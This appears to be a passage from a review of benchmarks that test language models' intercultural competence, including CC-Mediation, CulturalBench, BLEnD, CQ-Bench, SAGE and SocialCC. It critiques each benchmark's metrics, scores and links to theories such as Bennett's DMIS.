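A rater therefore needs to see both the question and the reply, and to know whether a cultural difference matters to the answer. Evaluators could check their raters, human or machine, by having them label the replies to pairs like the nurse's two questions. If a rater labels both replies Minimization, that rater is reacting to the phrase.

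### How CC-Mediation works

The most ambitious attempt to use the stages as a scale is CC-Mediation, which Lee and colleagues published in September 2026. It tests whether a language model can mediate a quarrel between two simulated people from different countries. It assigns stages to those two people's remarks, and a high score means that a speaker's remarks became more ethnorelative after the model stepped in. It doesn't assign stages to the model's own replies, so the score doesn't show how the model itself frames other cultures.

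This use of the DMIS is close to its original purpose of helping trainers decide what to do next. Lee and colleagues wrote a guideline for each of the three ethnocentric stages. In Denial, the mediator should gently draw attention to a difference the speakers haven't noticed. In Defense, it should stress shared concerns and avoid direct contrasts. In Minimization, it should help each speaker see their own habits as cultural. The researchers point out that advice suited to Defense would backfire in Minimization, because stressing shared concerns would confirm the belief that everyone is the same.

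The benchmark has 1,661 dialogues of about ten turns each, 1,503 for training and 158 for testing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, plays both speakers. The scenarios come from an earlier benchmark, SocialCC, and involve speakers from different countries with opposing values. Each dialogue starts with a harmless topic, such as choosing a present. At a chosen turn, one speaker receives a hidden instruction to voice the disagreement in the style of Denial, Defense or Minimization. A mediator then steps in and the conversation continues. GPT-4o-mini also labels each turn with a stage, from the conflict onwards.

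In one dialogue, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore are choosing a housewarming gift for a friend and start arguing about the friend's neighbours. Ryan thinks heavy drinkers liven up a building. Mia replies that this is "not how it works" and that good neighbours are considerate and quiet, a response that counts as Defense. Without a mediator, she stays in Defense and ends the conversation with "GOOD BYE!" Lee and colleagues treat this ending as part of the breakdown, but they instructed speakers to end with exactly those words once they had achieved their goals.

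In the mediated version, the mediator asks both speakers what makes a good neighbour. Mia still objects to heavy drinking, but she explains her reasons and agrees that having fun is fine. The labeller puts all four remaining turns at Acceptance. This fits Bennett's theory, in which accepting a difference doesn't require liking it.

The example also shows that wording alone reveals little about a speaker's stage. Lee and colleagues count "in our culture" as a sign of Defense when Mia uses it, but in another dialogue they give "in my culture" as evidence of Acceptance. Some of the Acceptance turns also fall short by Holliday's standards, because they still treat countries as uniform. Ryan explains that social gatherings are a big part of Cypriot culture, and Mia speaks for Singapore.

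### The two metrics

For each turn, the labeller gives a probability to each of the six stages, numbered 0 to 5. The first metric, trajectory AUC (for "area under the curve"), uses only the most probable stage:

*p*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) − *s*(before)

Trajectory AUC = ∫₀¹ *p*(*τ*) d*τ*

Here *s*(*t*) is the number of the most probable stage at turn *t*, and *s*(before) is the same number just before the intervention. The progress *p* is the difference between them, and *τ* is time, rescaled so that the conversation ends at 1. The integral is therefore roughly the average number of steps gained over the rest of the conversation. Mia goes from Defense (1) to Acceptance (3), so if she stays there throughout, her AUC is 2. If she had fallen back to Defense halfway through, it would have been about 1.

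The highest score a mediator can realistically get depends on the speaker's starting stage. Hardly any speaker in the dialogues goes beyond Acceptance, so a speaker who starts in Denial can gain 3 steps, one in Defense 2, and one in Minimization only 1. A mediator who handled every case of Minimization perfectly would average a gain of 1 step, which looks poor beside a mediocre performance on Denial. Separate averages for the three starting stages would avoid this problem, but the main results combine them.

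The second metric, the signed Wasserstein-1 distance, uses all the probabilities. It measures how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far, to turn the distribution before the intervention into the one after it:

*W*₁ = sign(*E*after − *E*before) × Σ |*F*before(*i*) − *F*after(*i*)| × (*s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ)

The sum runs from *i* = 0 to 4. *F*(*i*) is the probability that the speaker is at stage *i* or lower, and *sᵢ* is the position of stage *i* on the scale. *E* is the average position, so the sign is positive if the speaker has moved towards Integration overall.

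Suppose the labeller gives a speaker 0.1 for Denial, 0.7 for Defense and 0.2 for Minimization before the intervention. Afterwards it gives 0.2 for Defense, 0.3 for Minimization and 0.5 for Acceptance.

| At this stage or lower | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Defense | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Minimization | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

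If all stages are one step apart, the distance is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2. The result is +1.2 because the average position rises, from 1.1 to 2.3. If the step from Minimization to Acceptance counts double, the third difference becomes 1.0 and the result is +1.7. The AUC uses only the most probable stage, which rises by two steps, from Defense to Acceptance.

The signed distance can give odd results when the labeller is unsure whether a speaker has moved up or down the scale. Suppose the labeller first places a speaker at Minimization with certainty, then gives 0.49 to Defense and 0.51 to Acceptance. The average barely moves, from 2 to 2.02, but the distance is +1.0 because all the probability has shifted by one step. Swapping the two probabilities changes the distance to −1.0. The difference between the averages, +0.02 or −0.02, describes the change much better.

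The meaning of the probabilities is also unclear. In CC-Mediation, they are the probabilities the labeller assigns to the digits 1 to 6 as its answer. Bennett says that stages are best thought of as distributions of probability, which seems to support the method, but he means that a person's sensitivity at a given time is more likely to fit one stage than another. A 0.5 for Acceptance might mean that the speaker is halfway to that stage, or that the labeller split its probability between stages because the sentence was vague.

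### How the mediators did

Lee and colleagues tested six models. In the first test, each model read a whole dialogue and picked the turn at which a mediator should step in. In the second, it wrote the mediator's remark at the correct turn, with or without the guideline for the speaker's stage. All six models were released by early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the models in use at the end of 2026.

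| Model | Correct turn | AUC without guideline | AUC with guideline | Signed *W*₁ with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 1.28 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 1.44 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 1.25 | 1.45 | 0.96 |

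The models picked the correct turn between 11.3% and 35.8% of the time. The correct turn was always one of six, so guessing would give about 17%. Two models did worse than that, and three did about twice as well. The paper's introduction and conclusion report accuracy below 33%, which is wrong for two of the six models. They also report an AUC at or below 1.3, but Gemini reached 1.44 even without a guideline.

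Most models chose a turn that was too early. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the third turn in 82% of the dialogues, although the correct turn was spread evenly from the third to the eighth. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models habitually choose by position and ignore the content. The models do have this habit, but some of their early choices may be reasonable. The turn marked correct is the one where the hidden instruction took effect, and the speakers have often started arguing by then. Ryan and Mia, for example, disagree about heavy drinkers for three turns before that point, and many human mediators would have stepped in sooner.

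Five of the six models were less accurate when asked to reason step by step. In that version, however, the model saw only the dialogue so far and had to decide after each turn whether to speak. A model slightly prone to interrupting too early gets several chances to make that mistake, so the drop doesn't show that reasoning itself lowers accuracy.

As mediators, the three larger or commercial models scored much higher on AUC than the three small ones. The guidelines helped less, adding between 0.03 and 0.20. For comparison, the benchmark's own mediations, which GPT-4o-mini wrote with the guidelines, averaged 1.64 on the test dialogues. The ranking also depends on the metric. With guidelines, Gemini came first on AUC but fourth on the signed distance.

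All the averages are positive, but they don't show how much the mediator contributed. GPT-4o-mini is a polite model, and the speakers it plays may calm down whenever a third person joins. Lee and colleagues show three quarrels with and without a mediator. The unmediated versions go badly, but they give no average for unmediated quarrels. A useful control would be a mediator who only says "let's all stay calm".

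Training on the benchmark raised timing accuracy from 32.7% to 98.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.0% to 96.9% for Gemma, and from 11.3% to 91.8% for Phi. These gains may partly reflect how the dialogues were made. The hidden instructions for Denial and Minimization include stock phrases that the speaker must use, so a model can learn to spot phrases such as "live and let live" without learning to follow a quarrel.

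To test whether the models had learned more than a template, the researchers retrained them without certain scenarios and then tested them on the ones left out. Leaving out one type of value or the five most common scenario texts hardly affected the two larger models' timing scores. Leaving out every scenario involving China, Canada or Japan lowered those scores to 84% and 79%, and the mediators' remarks followed the guidelines much less closely. Lee and colleagues infer that the models depend on knowledge of particular countries. But the country test removed 905 of the 1,661 scenarios, far more than the 330 and 222 removed in the other two tests, so some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set.

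The researchers also tested whether three models mediated poorly because they lacked knowledge. Before a model wrote anything, a simple classifier could read the speaker's stage from its internal activations almost perfectly. Without a guideline, the classifier's accuracy in the last layer fell to 83% by the end of the model's remark. The researchers conclude that the models represent the stage but lose that information while writing. It is doubtful that the models represent the stage, because a classifier could get it from the stock phrases alone, and the guideline states it outright.

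### How far people agreed with the labels

The appendix reports several checks with human raters. On the whole they support the benchmark, though less strongly than the paper suggests.

| What the raters judged | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the dialogue sounds natural | 159 | 86% yes |
| Whether the conflict of values comes across | 159 | 73% yes |
| Whether the labelled ethnocentric stage is right | 117 | 72.6% agreed |
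| Whether the label "Acceptance" is right | 60 | 73.3% agreed |
| Which of two mediations worked better | 93 | 72.0% matched the metrics |

Agreement on the ethnocentric stages was 82.1% for Minimization and 77.5% for Defense, but only 57.9% for Denial. Raters saw a label and said whether they agreed with it, so chance agreement is more fairly set at one in two than at the one in three Lee and colleagues use, which is the chance of picking the right stage out of three. The Denial rate is too imprecise to distinguish from one in two, which is a weak result for dialogues written to display that stage. The phrase "at the end of the day" is listed as a sign of both Denial and Minimization, which probably made agreement less likely.

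Three experts each judged a different set of 20 turns for Acceptance, so their verdicts can't show whether two experts would agree about the same turn. The Acceptance label matters most because reaching that stage usually counts as success.

In another check, six raters judged 30 mediations on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated with the AUC at .64 when the question used the definition of Acceptance, but at .37 when they were simply asked whether the mediator had helped the speakers understand each other better. Both correlations may be inflated because half the cases came from a group with high AUCs and half from a group with low ones. On the simpler question, the high group averaged 3.62 and the low group 3.31. The AUC therefore follows Bennett's idea of progress fairly well but is only loosely related to ordinary helpfulness.

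The researchers also replaced GPT-4o-mini with other models as mediator, speaker and labeller. The average AUC stayed between 0.71 and 0.90 in the seven combinations they report, so the positive scores don't depend on one model labelling its own output. But LLM judges may share the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't show that the stages are right.

The table of labels contains arithmetic errors. The rows for the conflict turn add up to 1,662, about one for each dialogue, but the printed subtotal is 3,031. The rows for the turns after the conflict add up to 13,826, but the printed subtotal is 13,376. The practical effect is small, since Lee and colleagues report that Acceptance makes up 56.6% of the turns after the conflict, and the rows give 54.8%.

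### Spacing, missing stages and lasting change

Both metrics assume that the stages are equally spaced, but the DMIS gives only their order, and even the evidence for that order comes mainly from trainers' observations. Bennett's descriptions suggest that the step from Minimization to Acceptance is the largest of the early ones. He writes that Minimization leaves the essential experience of ethnocentrism unchanged and that people first experience their own culture as relative at Acceptance.

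The spacing between stages can change which mediator scores higher. Suppose one mediator moves a speaker from Denial to Minimization, and another moves a speaker from Minimization to Acceptance. With equal steps, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1. If the step to Acceptance counts double, they tie, and if it counts triple, the second scores higher. Bennett's theory doesn't specify the spacing, so researchers should report whether their ranking stays the same under several plausible spacings. The formula for the signed distance already allows different spacings.

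Very few turns reach the top two stages of the scale. After the conflict, only 23 turns are labeled Adaptation and none are labeled Integration. Lee and colleagues reply that people seldom reach these stages in a single conversation, which is fair. But with so few examples, CC-Mediation in practice has a four-stage scale, and nobody has checked the labels for the top two stages.

One of the few Adaptation labels, given to Ryan in his unmediated quarrel with Mia, looks wrong. Ryan says that Cypriots embrace a lively atmosphere and that welcoming heavy drinkers is a matter of being open-minded. Adaptation requires taking the other person's point of view, but he is restating his own. Two turns later, the labeller puts him at Minimization.

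In Bennett's theory, a stage is a lasting way of perceiving difference, so people don't go back and forth like this. Lee and colleagues deliberately treat a stage as something a speaker expresses at one moment, and they say that the IDI does the same. Bennett instead complains that the IDI's scoring turns sensitivity into an internal quality that a person has more or less of, much like IQ. He also rejects the idea that someone can be at different stages towards different cultures, since the capacity to adapt, once acquired, can apply to any culture.

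The momentary reading makes sense for simulated speakers because they have no lasting orientation to measure. They are told that their cultural value never changes and that they must not admit being wrong. A mediator can therefore change how Mia talks about heavy drinkers, but not what she thinks of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a remark labelled Acceptance may only be an attempt to save face or avoid conflict.

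A change of tone may be enough for a moderator of an online forum. Showing that mediation makes people more interculturally sensitive would require a study with human participants who meet again some weeks later and disagree about something else.

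## Testing cultural knowledge and awareness of variation

Knowledge seems to be the easiest part of the human models to apply to a machine. An evaluator can ask a chatbot what people in Lima eat for breakfast without deciding whether the chatbot has attitudes or a home culture, and a program can grade the answer. This probably explains why every paper on cultural competence that Fang and colleagues counted covered knowledge.

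### What the human models mean by knowledge

In the human models, intercultural competence requires more than knowing facts such as what people eat for breakfast. The table lists the kinds of knowledge that Deardorff's panel and the CQ model include. Understanding world views, for example, means knowing why people do something as well as what they do.

| Kind of knowledge | What a person might know | How far benchmarks cover it |
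|---|---|---|
| One's own culture | That "we must have lunch sometime" is often not an invitation, and that a foreigner may take it as one | Hardly at all |
| Facts about other cultures | How people in Singapore reserve a seat | Most questions in most benchmarks |
| How cultures differ in general | That dinner time varies between countries, so it is worth checking | A few experiments that leave out the country |
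| World views | Why a family might treat a day for the dead as a cheerful occasion | Some tests built around concepts |
| Language in its social setting | When a polite "yes" means "no" | Occasionally, as one criterion among several |

People can know facts about their own culture without noticing how it shapes their behaviour. An American can know the date of Thanksgiving and still not realise that his way of disagreeing in meetings is American. Benchmark questions about American holidays test only factual knowledge, so they don't show whether a model with mostly American default assumptions can identify those assumptions as American.

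Some cultural benchmarks test which values a model leans towards rather than what it knows about cultures. *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gave 17 models 2,953 questions, each with two options that reflect different values. GPT-4, for example, tended to prefer equality to hierarchy, but a model with that preference could still know how a hierarchical office works.

### CulturalBench

In Singapore, people often reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions about this and other customs from 45 countries and regions. Contributors suggested customs from their own lives and wrote multiple-choice questions with the help of an AI assistant. They could then revise the questions to make them harder for a model. Five people from each region checked the questions, and the researchers kept only those with at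 least one answer that four of the five accepted.

The benchmark has two versions. In the easy one, the model picks one of four options. In the hard one, the model receives each option separately, judges it true or false, and gets credit for the question only if all four judgments are right.

| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.25% |
| OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models | 89.6% | about 61% |
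| People | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The researchers think the easy version overstates what models know, because a simple program they wrote got 40.4% right while ignoring the question. It picked the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name, as chopsticks are with China.

But the hard version probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. A model that got 88.5% of the single judgments right would get all four right about 61% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The human checkers also saw the four options together, which makes it easier to tell the usual custom from one that happens only sometimes.

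The checkers answered questions about the place where they grew up, while o1 answered questions about all 45 places. Few people from Peru would get 92% on questions about Zimbabwe, so the human figure doesn't measure intercultural knowledge either.

Models did worst on questions with several correct answers. Chinese people use chopsticks every day, but they also use spoons, and a model that accepts only chopsticks fails the question. In the hard version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on those with several. For people, the difference was only 6.1 points. This result is useful because a model that knows only the most typical custom is likely to stereotype. However, o1 dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

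### BLEnD and its 2026 extension

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models on everyday matters that people rarely write down, such as a common snack for preschool children. Five people in each of 16 countries and regions answered each of the same 500 questions. These questions have no official answers, so a model's short answer counts as correct if it matches one that a local person gave. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other countries.

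Models from 2024 did much better on some countries than others. Sixteen models averaged 79% on questions about the United States asked in English but 12% on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to more than 30 language-culture pairings and turned it into a competition. The table gives averages for the newly added pairings.

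| System | Short answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Best ranked short-answer entry, using GPT-5.2 and a search of cultural texts | 59.5% | – |
| Best ranked multiple-choice entry, using GPT-5 mini | – | 94.8% |

The organisers left the original countries out of their main results because some newer models may have trained on the published answers. Some entries had perfect scores for China.

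The test format can affect a score more than the choice of model does. GPT-4.1 scored 41% on Ireland with short answers in Irish, 60% with short answers in English, and 91% with multiple choice. A developer could report any of these scores as the model's knowledge of Irish culture. Testing in English doesn't always raise the score. For France, GPT-4.1 scored 78.6% in the local language and 67.4% in English.

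Short-answer scores are probably too low. The scoring program accepts only matching words, allowing for differences such as word endings. When one team had people grade its answers in Persian, the score rose by 18 percentage points. Local people also sometimes disagree. In the original data, the most popular answer to a question got just over three of the five votes on average, so a sixth person might have given some of the answers marked wrong.

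Other tests from 2026 also suggest that everyday life is harder for models than history. In *PUMA* (2026), a Polish benchmark that uses images and documents, Claude Fable 5 averaged 78.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 61.7. Half of the average comes from reading text in images and handling documents, which need not involve much cultural knowledge. Fable 5 scored 76 on history and culture and 62 on pictures of contemporary life, its lowest score in any category. Opus 4.7 scored 62 on history and culture and 36 on contemporary life.

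### What a high score shows about a machine

Someone who knows that people in Singapore reserve tables with tissue packets has probably eaten there, watched others do it, and perhaps annoyed somebody by moving a packet. People who know many customs have usually met those who follow them and had to get along with them. A model may have learned the same fact from a travel blog, so its score is good evidence that it knows the custom, but not that it has had any of the practice that usually comes with such knowledge in people.

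Rockstuhl and Van Dyne's meta-analysis found a weak link between knowledge and skill in people. Evaluators therefore have little reason to assume a strong link in AI systems, which learn very differently.

Models' mistakes also suggest that their knowledge is organised differently from people's. A person who has travelled in South-East Asia might mistake a Lao dish for a Thai one, but probably not for a Polish one. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026) tests knowledge of food with images as well as text. GPT-5, set to reason at length, got 57.1% right, where guessing would give 25%. When it chose the wrong cuisine, that cuisine was from the same cultural family as the right one 17.9% of the time, close to the 18.1% expected by chance. With 162 errors, the test could have missed a slight preference for neighbouring cuisines but not a strong one.

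A low score also has more than one explanation. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested models on 270 names from the mythologies of ten cultures. A simple classifier identified the right culture from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B in 88% of cases, but the model's own answers were right in only 25%. The model may therefore encode cultural information that its answers don't reflect. However, the classifier was already right in 53% of cases at the input layer, before the model had done any real processing. The spelling of a name like Quetzalcoatl is a strong clue to its culture, so the 88% overstates how much information about the myths the model encodes.

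Human grading of longer answers can fail to separate richness from accuracy. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), graders gave eight models up to two points each for accuracy, richness, quality of the Igbo, and fit with the situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's knowledge scores were five times as high as those of the next best model. The scores for accuracy and richness were nearly identical, because each question was about one specific thing, and elaborating on a wrong answer earned nothing. To test richness separately, an evaluator needs questions with several good answers, such as the one about Chinese utensils.

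### Inferring values that nobody states

CQ-Bench is meant to go beyond recall by testing whether a model can work out people's values from casual conversation. Liu and colleagues took statements from international opinion surveys and randomly assigned an attitude to each. Each story hints at five of the resulting values. GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories and rewrote any line in which a character was too explicit. For example, a character who had said outright that voters are often bribed would instead mention rumours about elections.

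The models had three tasks. In one, they picked the values from a list, and the best models slightly outscored three human participants. In attitude detection, they read a statement and chose the characters' attitude to it. In value extraction, they named the values without a list, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Task | Model scores (0 to 1) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude detection | o1 0.62, DeepSeek-R1 0.64, o3-mini 0.66 | 0.69 |
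| Value extraction | o3-mini 0.60, o1 0.62, DeepSeek-R1 0.74 | – |

Attitude detection was hard because some options differed only slightly, such as "not often" and "not at all often". When the researchers merged similar options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 0.84. The neutral option also caused mistakes. On one set of questions, o3-mini was right 91% of the time when it could choose only between agreeing and disagreeing, but 81% when it could also choose "neither", which was never the right answer. The models did worst on questions about religious values.

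All these models are now old. The human scores are rough because the three participants read only 25 stories. The answer key also contains some errors. Liu and colleagues kept a value only if GPT-4o judged that all the characters held to it, but human checkers agreed with just 87.4% of those judgments.

The theory of cultural intelligence (CQ) had little influence on CQ-Bench's questions. Liu and colleagues borrow Earley and Ang's idea that CQ is an outsider's ability to interpret unfamiliar cues. But a randomly chosen set of five attitudes doesn't belong to any real culture, and in most of the stories all the characters share it, so nobody has to be an outsider. CQ-Bench is a reasonable test of inferring what people leave unsaid, which an outsider needs to do, but a model could do well on it and still misread a real Indonesian office.

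### Concepts without a counterpart

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (December 2025) introduces SAGE, a benchmark that tests whether models understand concepts that don't match across cultures. The Chinese *yuan*, for example, is roughly the fated chance that brings people together, and the Spanish *destino* is a poor translation. Four experts helped select 210 such concepts, from metaphors to ideas about the cosmos, and the researchers built 4,530 questions around them in Chinese and Spanish. Each question describes a situation without naming the concept, so the model has to recognise it.

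Many wrong options are typical misreadings, such as assuming that a symbol means the same thing to everyone, which is close to Bennett's Minimization. Other options are to politely ask the other person to explain the symbol. When this is the right answer, a model could choose it for its friendly tone without knowing the concept.

The researchers tested seven models, first with no help, then with a one-sentence definition of the concept, and then with a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. The table gives the scores for five of the models, Chinese first and Spanish second.

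| Model | No help | Definition | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.85 / 0.62 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.89 / 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.31 |

The researchers conclude that the models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. That doesn't follow, because a detailed explanation of the cultural difference supplies the knowledge, which the models may not have had beforehand. An evaluator could distinguish a failure to apply knowledge from a lack of it by first asking the model to define each concept, then looking only at situations involving concepts it had defined correctly.

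The lowest scores are also suspicious. True-or-false questions make up a fifth of the benchmark, so guessing on those alone should give a score of about 0.10. Yet the smallest Llama model, not shown in the table, scored 0.04 in Chinese and 0.03 in Spanish. The researchers count a missing answer as wrong, and this model probably often failed to answer in the required form.

SAGE takes little from the German psychologist Alexander Thomas's model of intercultural competence. The researchers credit him with their four types of situation: adapting to a new group, resolving conflicts, communicating, and making decisions. But an appendix says that Byram and other classic models informed these types. SAGE's concepts come from other traditions, including the history of ideas. Its 15 settings also cover the four types unevenly. Most are occasions for misreading a symbol. They include film discussions,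 song lyrics and dream workshops, but no business negotiation or medical decision. The reference to Thomas is therefore no evidence that a high score reflects intercultural competence as he understood it.

### The octopus and the pairs of friends

No benchmark can cover every culture, so some users will come from groups it left out. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, therefore argue that evaluators should test how a system handles a culture it doesn't know. Their argument extends a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that learns to imitate human messages without understanding them.

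In the new version, a shipwreck strands two pairs of friends, with one friend from each pair on island A and the other on island B. They find an underwater telegraph, and the pairs take turns using it to chat. Each pair has its own history and way of talking. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns both pairs' patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers island A itself, and nobody notices.

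Then a second shipwreck strands a third pair. The friend on island A asks whether her companion is on the other island. The octopus has never seen these two communicate, and Saha and colleagues consider four things it might do:

1. It could deny that the companion is there. This would avoid detection, but the octopus doesn't understand enough to see why, and an AI system that did the same would be refusing to serve whole groups of people.
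2. It could answer in the style of the pairs it knows. The newcomer would soon find her friend incoherent, much as users from less documented cultures find that a chatbot makes things up.
3. It could alternate between listening and answering on a fixed schedule. Saha and colleagues compare this to retraining models on collections of cultural data, which always lag behind because new groups keep arriving.
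4. It could notice that the pattern is new, keep the conversation going while it learns, and learn from as few messages as possible.

Saha and colleagues want AI systems to follow the fourth strategy, which they call meta-cultural competence, a term from research on people. The linguist Farzad Sharifian uses it to mean being aware that cultures vary, explaining one's own assumptions when others may not share them, and asking when a meaning is unclear. The psychologists Leung and colleagues use it to mean knowing how common a belief or preference is within another culture. For example, a tourist needs only ordinary cultural knowledge to know that most Finns like saunas, but needs meta-cultural knowledge to estimate how many don't.

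The thought experiment is a good argument against relying on ever longer lists of customs. But it treats two friends' shared memories as a culture, and no general ability would tell the octopus what they did on holiday ten years ago. Real cultures overlap more than private memories do, so knowing about Norway helps somewhat with Sweden. A chatbot can also ask about what it doesn't know, while the octopus has to hide its ignorance.

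Meta-cultural competence covers part of metacognitive CQ. The engineer who suspected that silence might not mean agreement first had to know that silence can mean different things. Saha and colleagues call this knowledge variational awareness, and it is the only part of meta-cultural competence they measure.

### Measuring awareness of variation

Saha and colleagues measure variational awareness by how uncertain a model is before and after the question names a country. They use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

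*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the probability of answer *i*, and the sum runs over all possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely.

Take the question of which side of the road people drive on. In about two thirds of countries they drive on the right, and in about one third on the left. If the question names no country, the entropy is:

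*H* = −(⅔ × log₂ ⅔) − (⅓ × log₂ ⅓) = 0.39 + 0.53 = 0.92 bits

If the question names Kenya, the answer is certainly "left", and the entropy is 0. A model that knows driving customs vary should likewise be uncertain at first and much less so once it learns the country. The simplified score is the average drop in the model's entropy across countries:

Δ = average of [*H*(no country named) − *H*(country named)]

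Δ is positive if naming the country made the model more certain and negative if it made the model less certain. A negative Δ can occur when the model treats one country's custom as universal and is then asked about another country.

Saha and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions from an existing dataset, asking each question once without naming a country and once for each of five countries. They read the probability of each answer option directly from the model.

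| | China | India | Iran | Kenya | USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Δ | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Questions where the model became more certain | 40% | 48% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Correct answers | 44% | 44% | 44% | 48% | 36% |

For every country, naming it made the model more certain on fewer than half of the questions. Because there were only 25 questions and the results varied widely, only Iran's average clearly differs from zero. The model gave the fewest correct answers about the United States, although it was the only country with a positive average. Saha and colleagues present the experiment, which used a small model from 2024, only as an illustration. They conclude that knowledge and variational awareness are largely unrelated, but five countries are too few to establish that.

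A more basic problem is that the formula has no term for whether the answer is right. Suppose a model starts at 0.92 bits and is then told that the country is Kenya, where people drive on the left.

| Model's answer for Kenya | Entropy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 99% left, 1% right | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1% left, 99% right | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 60% left, 40% right | 0.97 | −0.05 |

When models are scored by entropy, one that is confidently wrong scores as well as one that is confidently right, and much better than one that leans cautiously towards the right answer. A tourist would be safest with the confidently right model, but much better off with the cautious model than with the confidently wrong one. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a model that predicts most countries drive on the right from one that predicts most drive on the left, because the probabilities are the same two numbers in a different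 order.

Saha and colleagues deliberately leave correctness out of Δ, since a model could know that a custom varies without knowing each country's version. This distinction is fair, and they report accuracy alongside Δ. Reporting Δ separately for the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong would be more informative. A large drop in uncertainty on the wrong ones would suggest that the model becomes confident simply because the question names a country.

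Driving is also an unusually simple example because the law sets the rule for a whole country. Breakfast in India varies by region, so a well-informed model should stay fairly uncertain after being given "India". The simplified score would penalize that uncertainty. Saha and colleagues also calculate what the entropy should be from the dataset's answers, which an evaluator could use to check whether the model's uncertainty falls by about the right amount.

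Developers of closed models often don't release the probabilities that the method needs. An evaluator can instead test the text that users will read, by asking the same question many times without naming a country and counting how often the reply mentions that the answer depends on where you are.

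## Testing adaptation during a conversation

A chatbot may know that Muslims fast during Ramadan and still suggest lunch to a user who has just mentioned a fasting colleague. Behavioural CQ and the skills in the process model both concern what someone does during an encounter, which a quiz about customs can't measure.

### What the evaluator has to build

To test adaptation, an evaluator needs a scenario, a conversation partner for the model, a cue that appears during the conversation, and a rule for scoring how the model's responses change.

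Suppose a user is planning a lunch to welcome new colleagues, and the chatbot has already suggested two restaurants. In the third message, the user mentions that Amina isn't eating before sunset this month. This remark is the cue to adapt, and the test would be much easier if the user also explained that Amina is Muslim and that it is Ramadan. A good reply would propose an evening meal or suggest asking Amina what she would like. When the user asks for an invitation two messages later, the chatbot's draft should also reflect the change.

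A scripted partner sends every model the same messages, so scores are easy to compare, but it can't answer the model's questions. A second language model playing the user can answer, although it may reveal the cue or be unrealistically patient. Real people provide the best evidence, but they are slow and expensive to recruit, and each behaves differently.

A chatbot that proposes dinner to everybody would seem to have adapted to Amina, so to score adaptation correctly, the evaluator has to run the same conversation without the cue and compare the two replies.

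### SocialCC

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *SocialCC*, wrote 3,060 scenarios by hand, covering 60 countries. In each one, two language models play characters who have something to settle, such as what to bring a friend in hospital. The model being tested knows who the characters are and what its own character wants. Its partner also has a cultural fact and a widely held value, along with instructions to cause trouble. The conversation has three steps:

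1. The partner proposes something unsuitable, such as celebrating at a pork buffet with a co-founder from Saudi Arabia. The tested model earns a point for awareness if it sees the problem unprompted.
2. If the model misses the problem, the partner hints that the idea might be inappropriate. The model earns a point for knowledge if it can name the custom.
3. The partner raises a matter on which more than 80% of people in some country agree, according to the World Values Survey. The model can earn another point for knowing the value, and from 0 to 3 for its behaviour.

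The delayed hint shows whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but fails to use it unprompted. GPT-4o, playing a Vietnamese student, first said the pork buffet sounded delicious. After the hint, it used knowledge it already had, saying that people in Saudi Arabia generally avoid pork, and suggested somewhere with a wider menu.

| Model | Noticed unprompted (0–1) | Knew the custom (0–1) | Knew the value (0–1) | Behaviour (0–3) |
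|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 1.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.64 |

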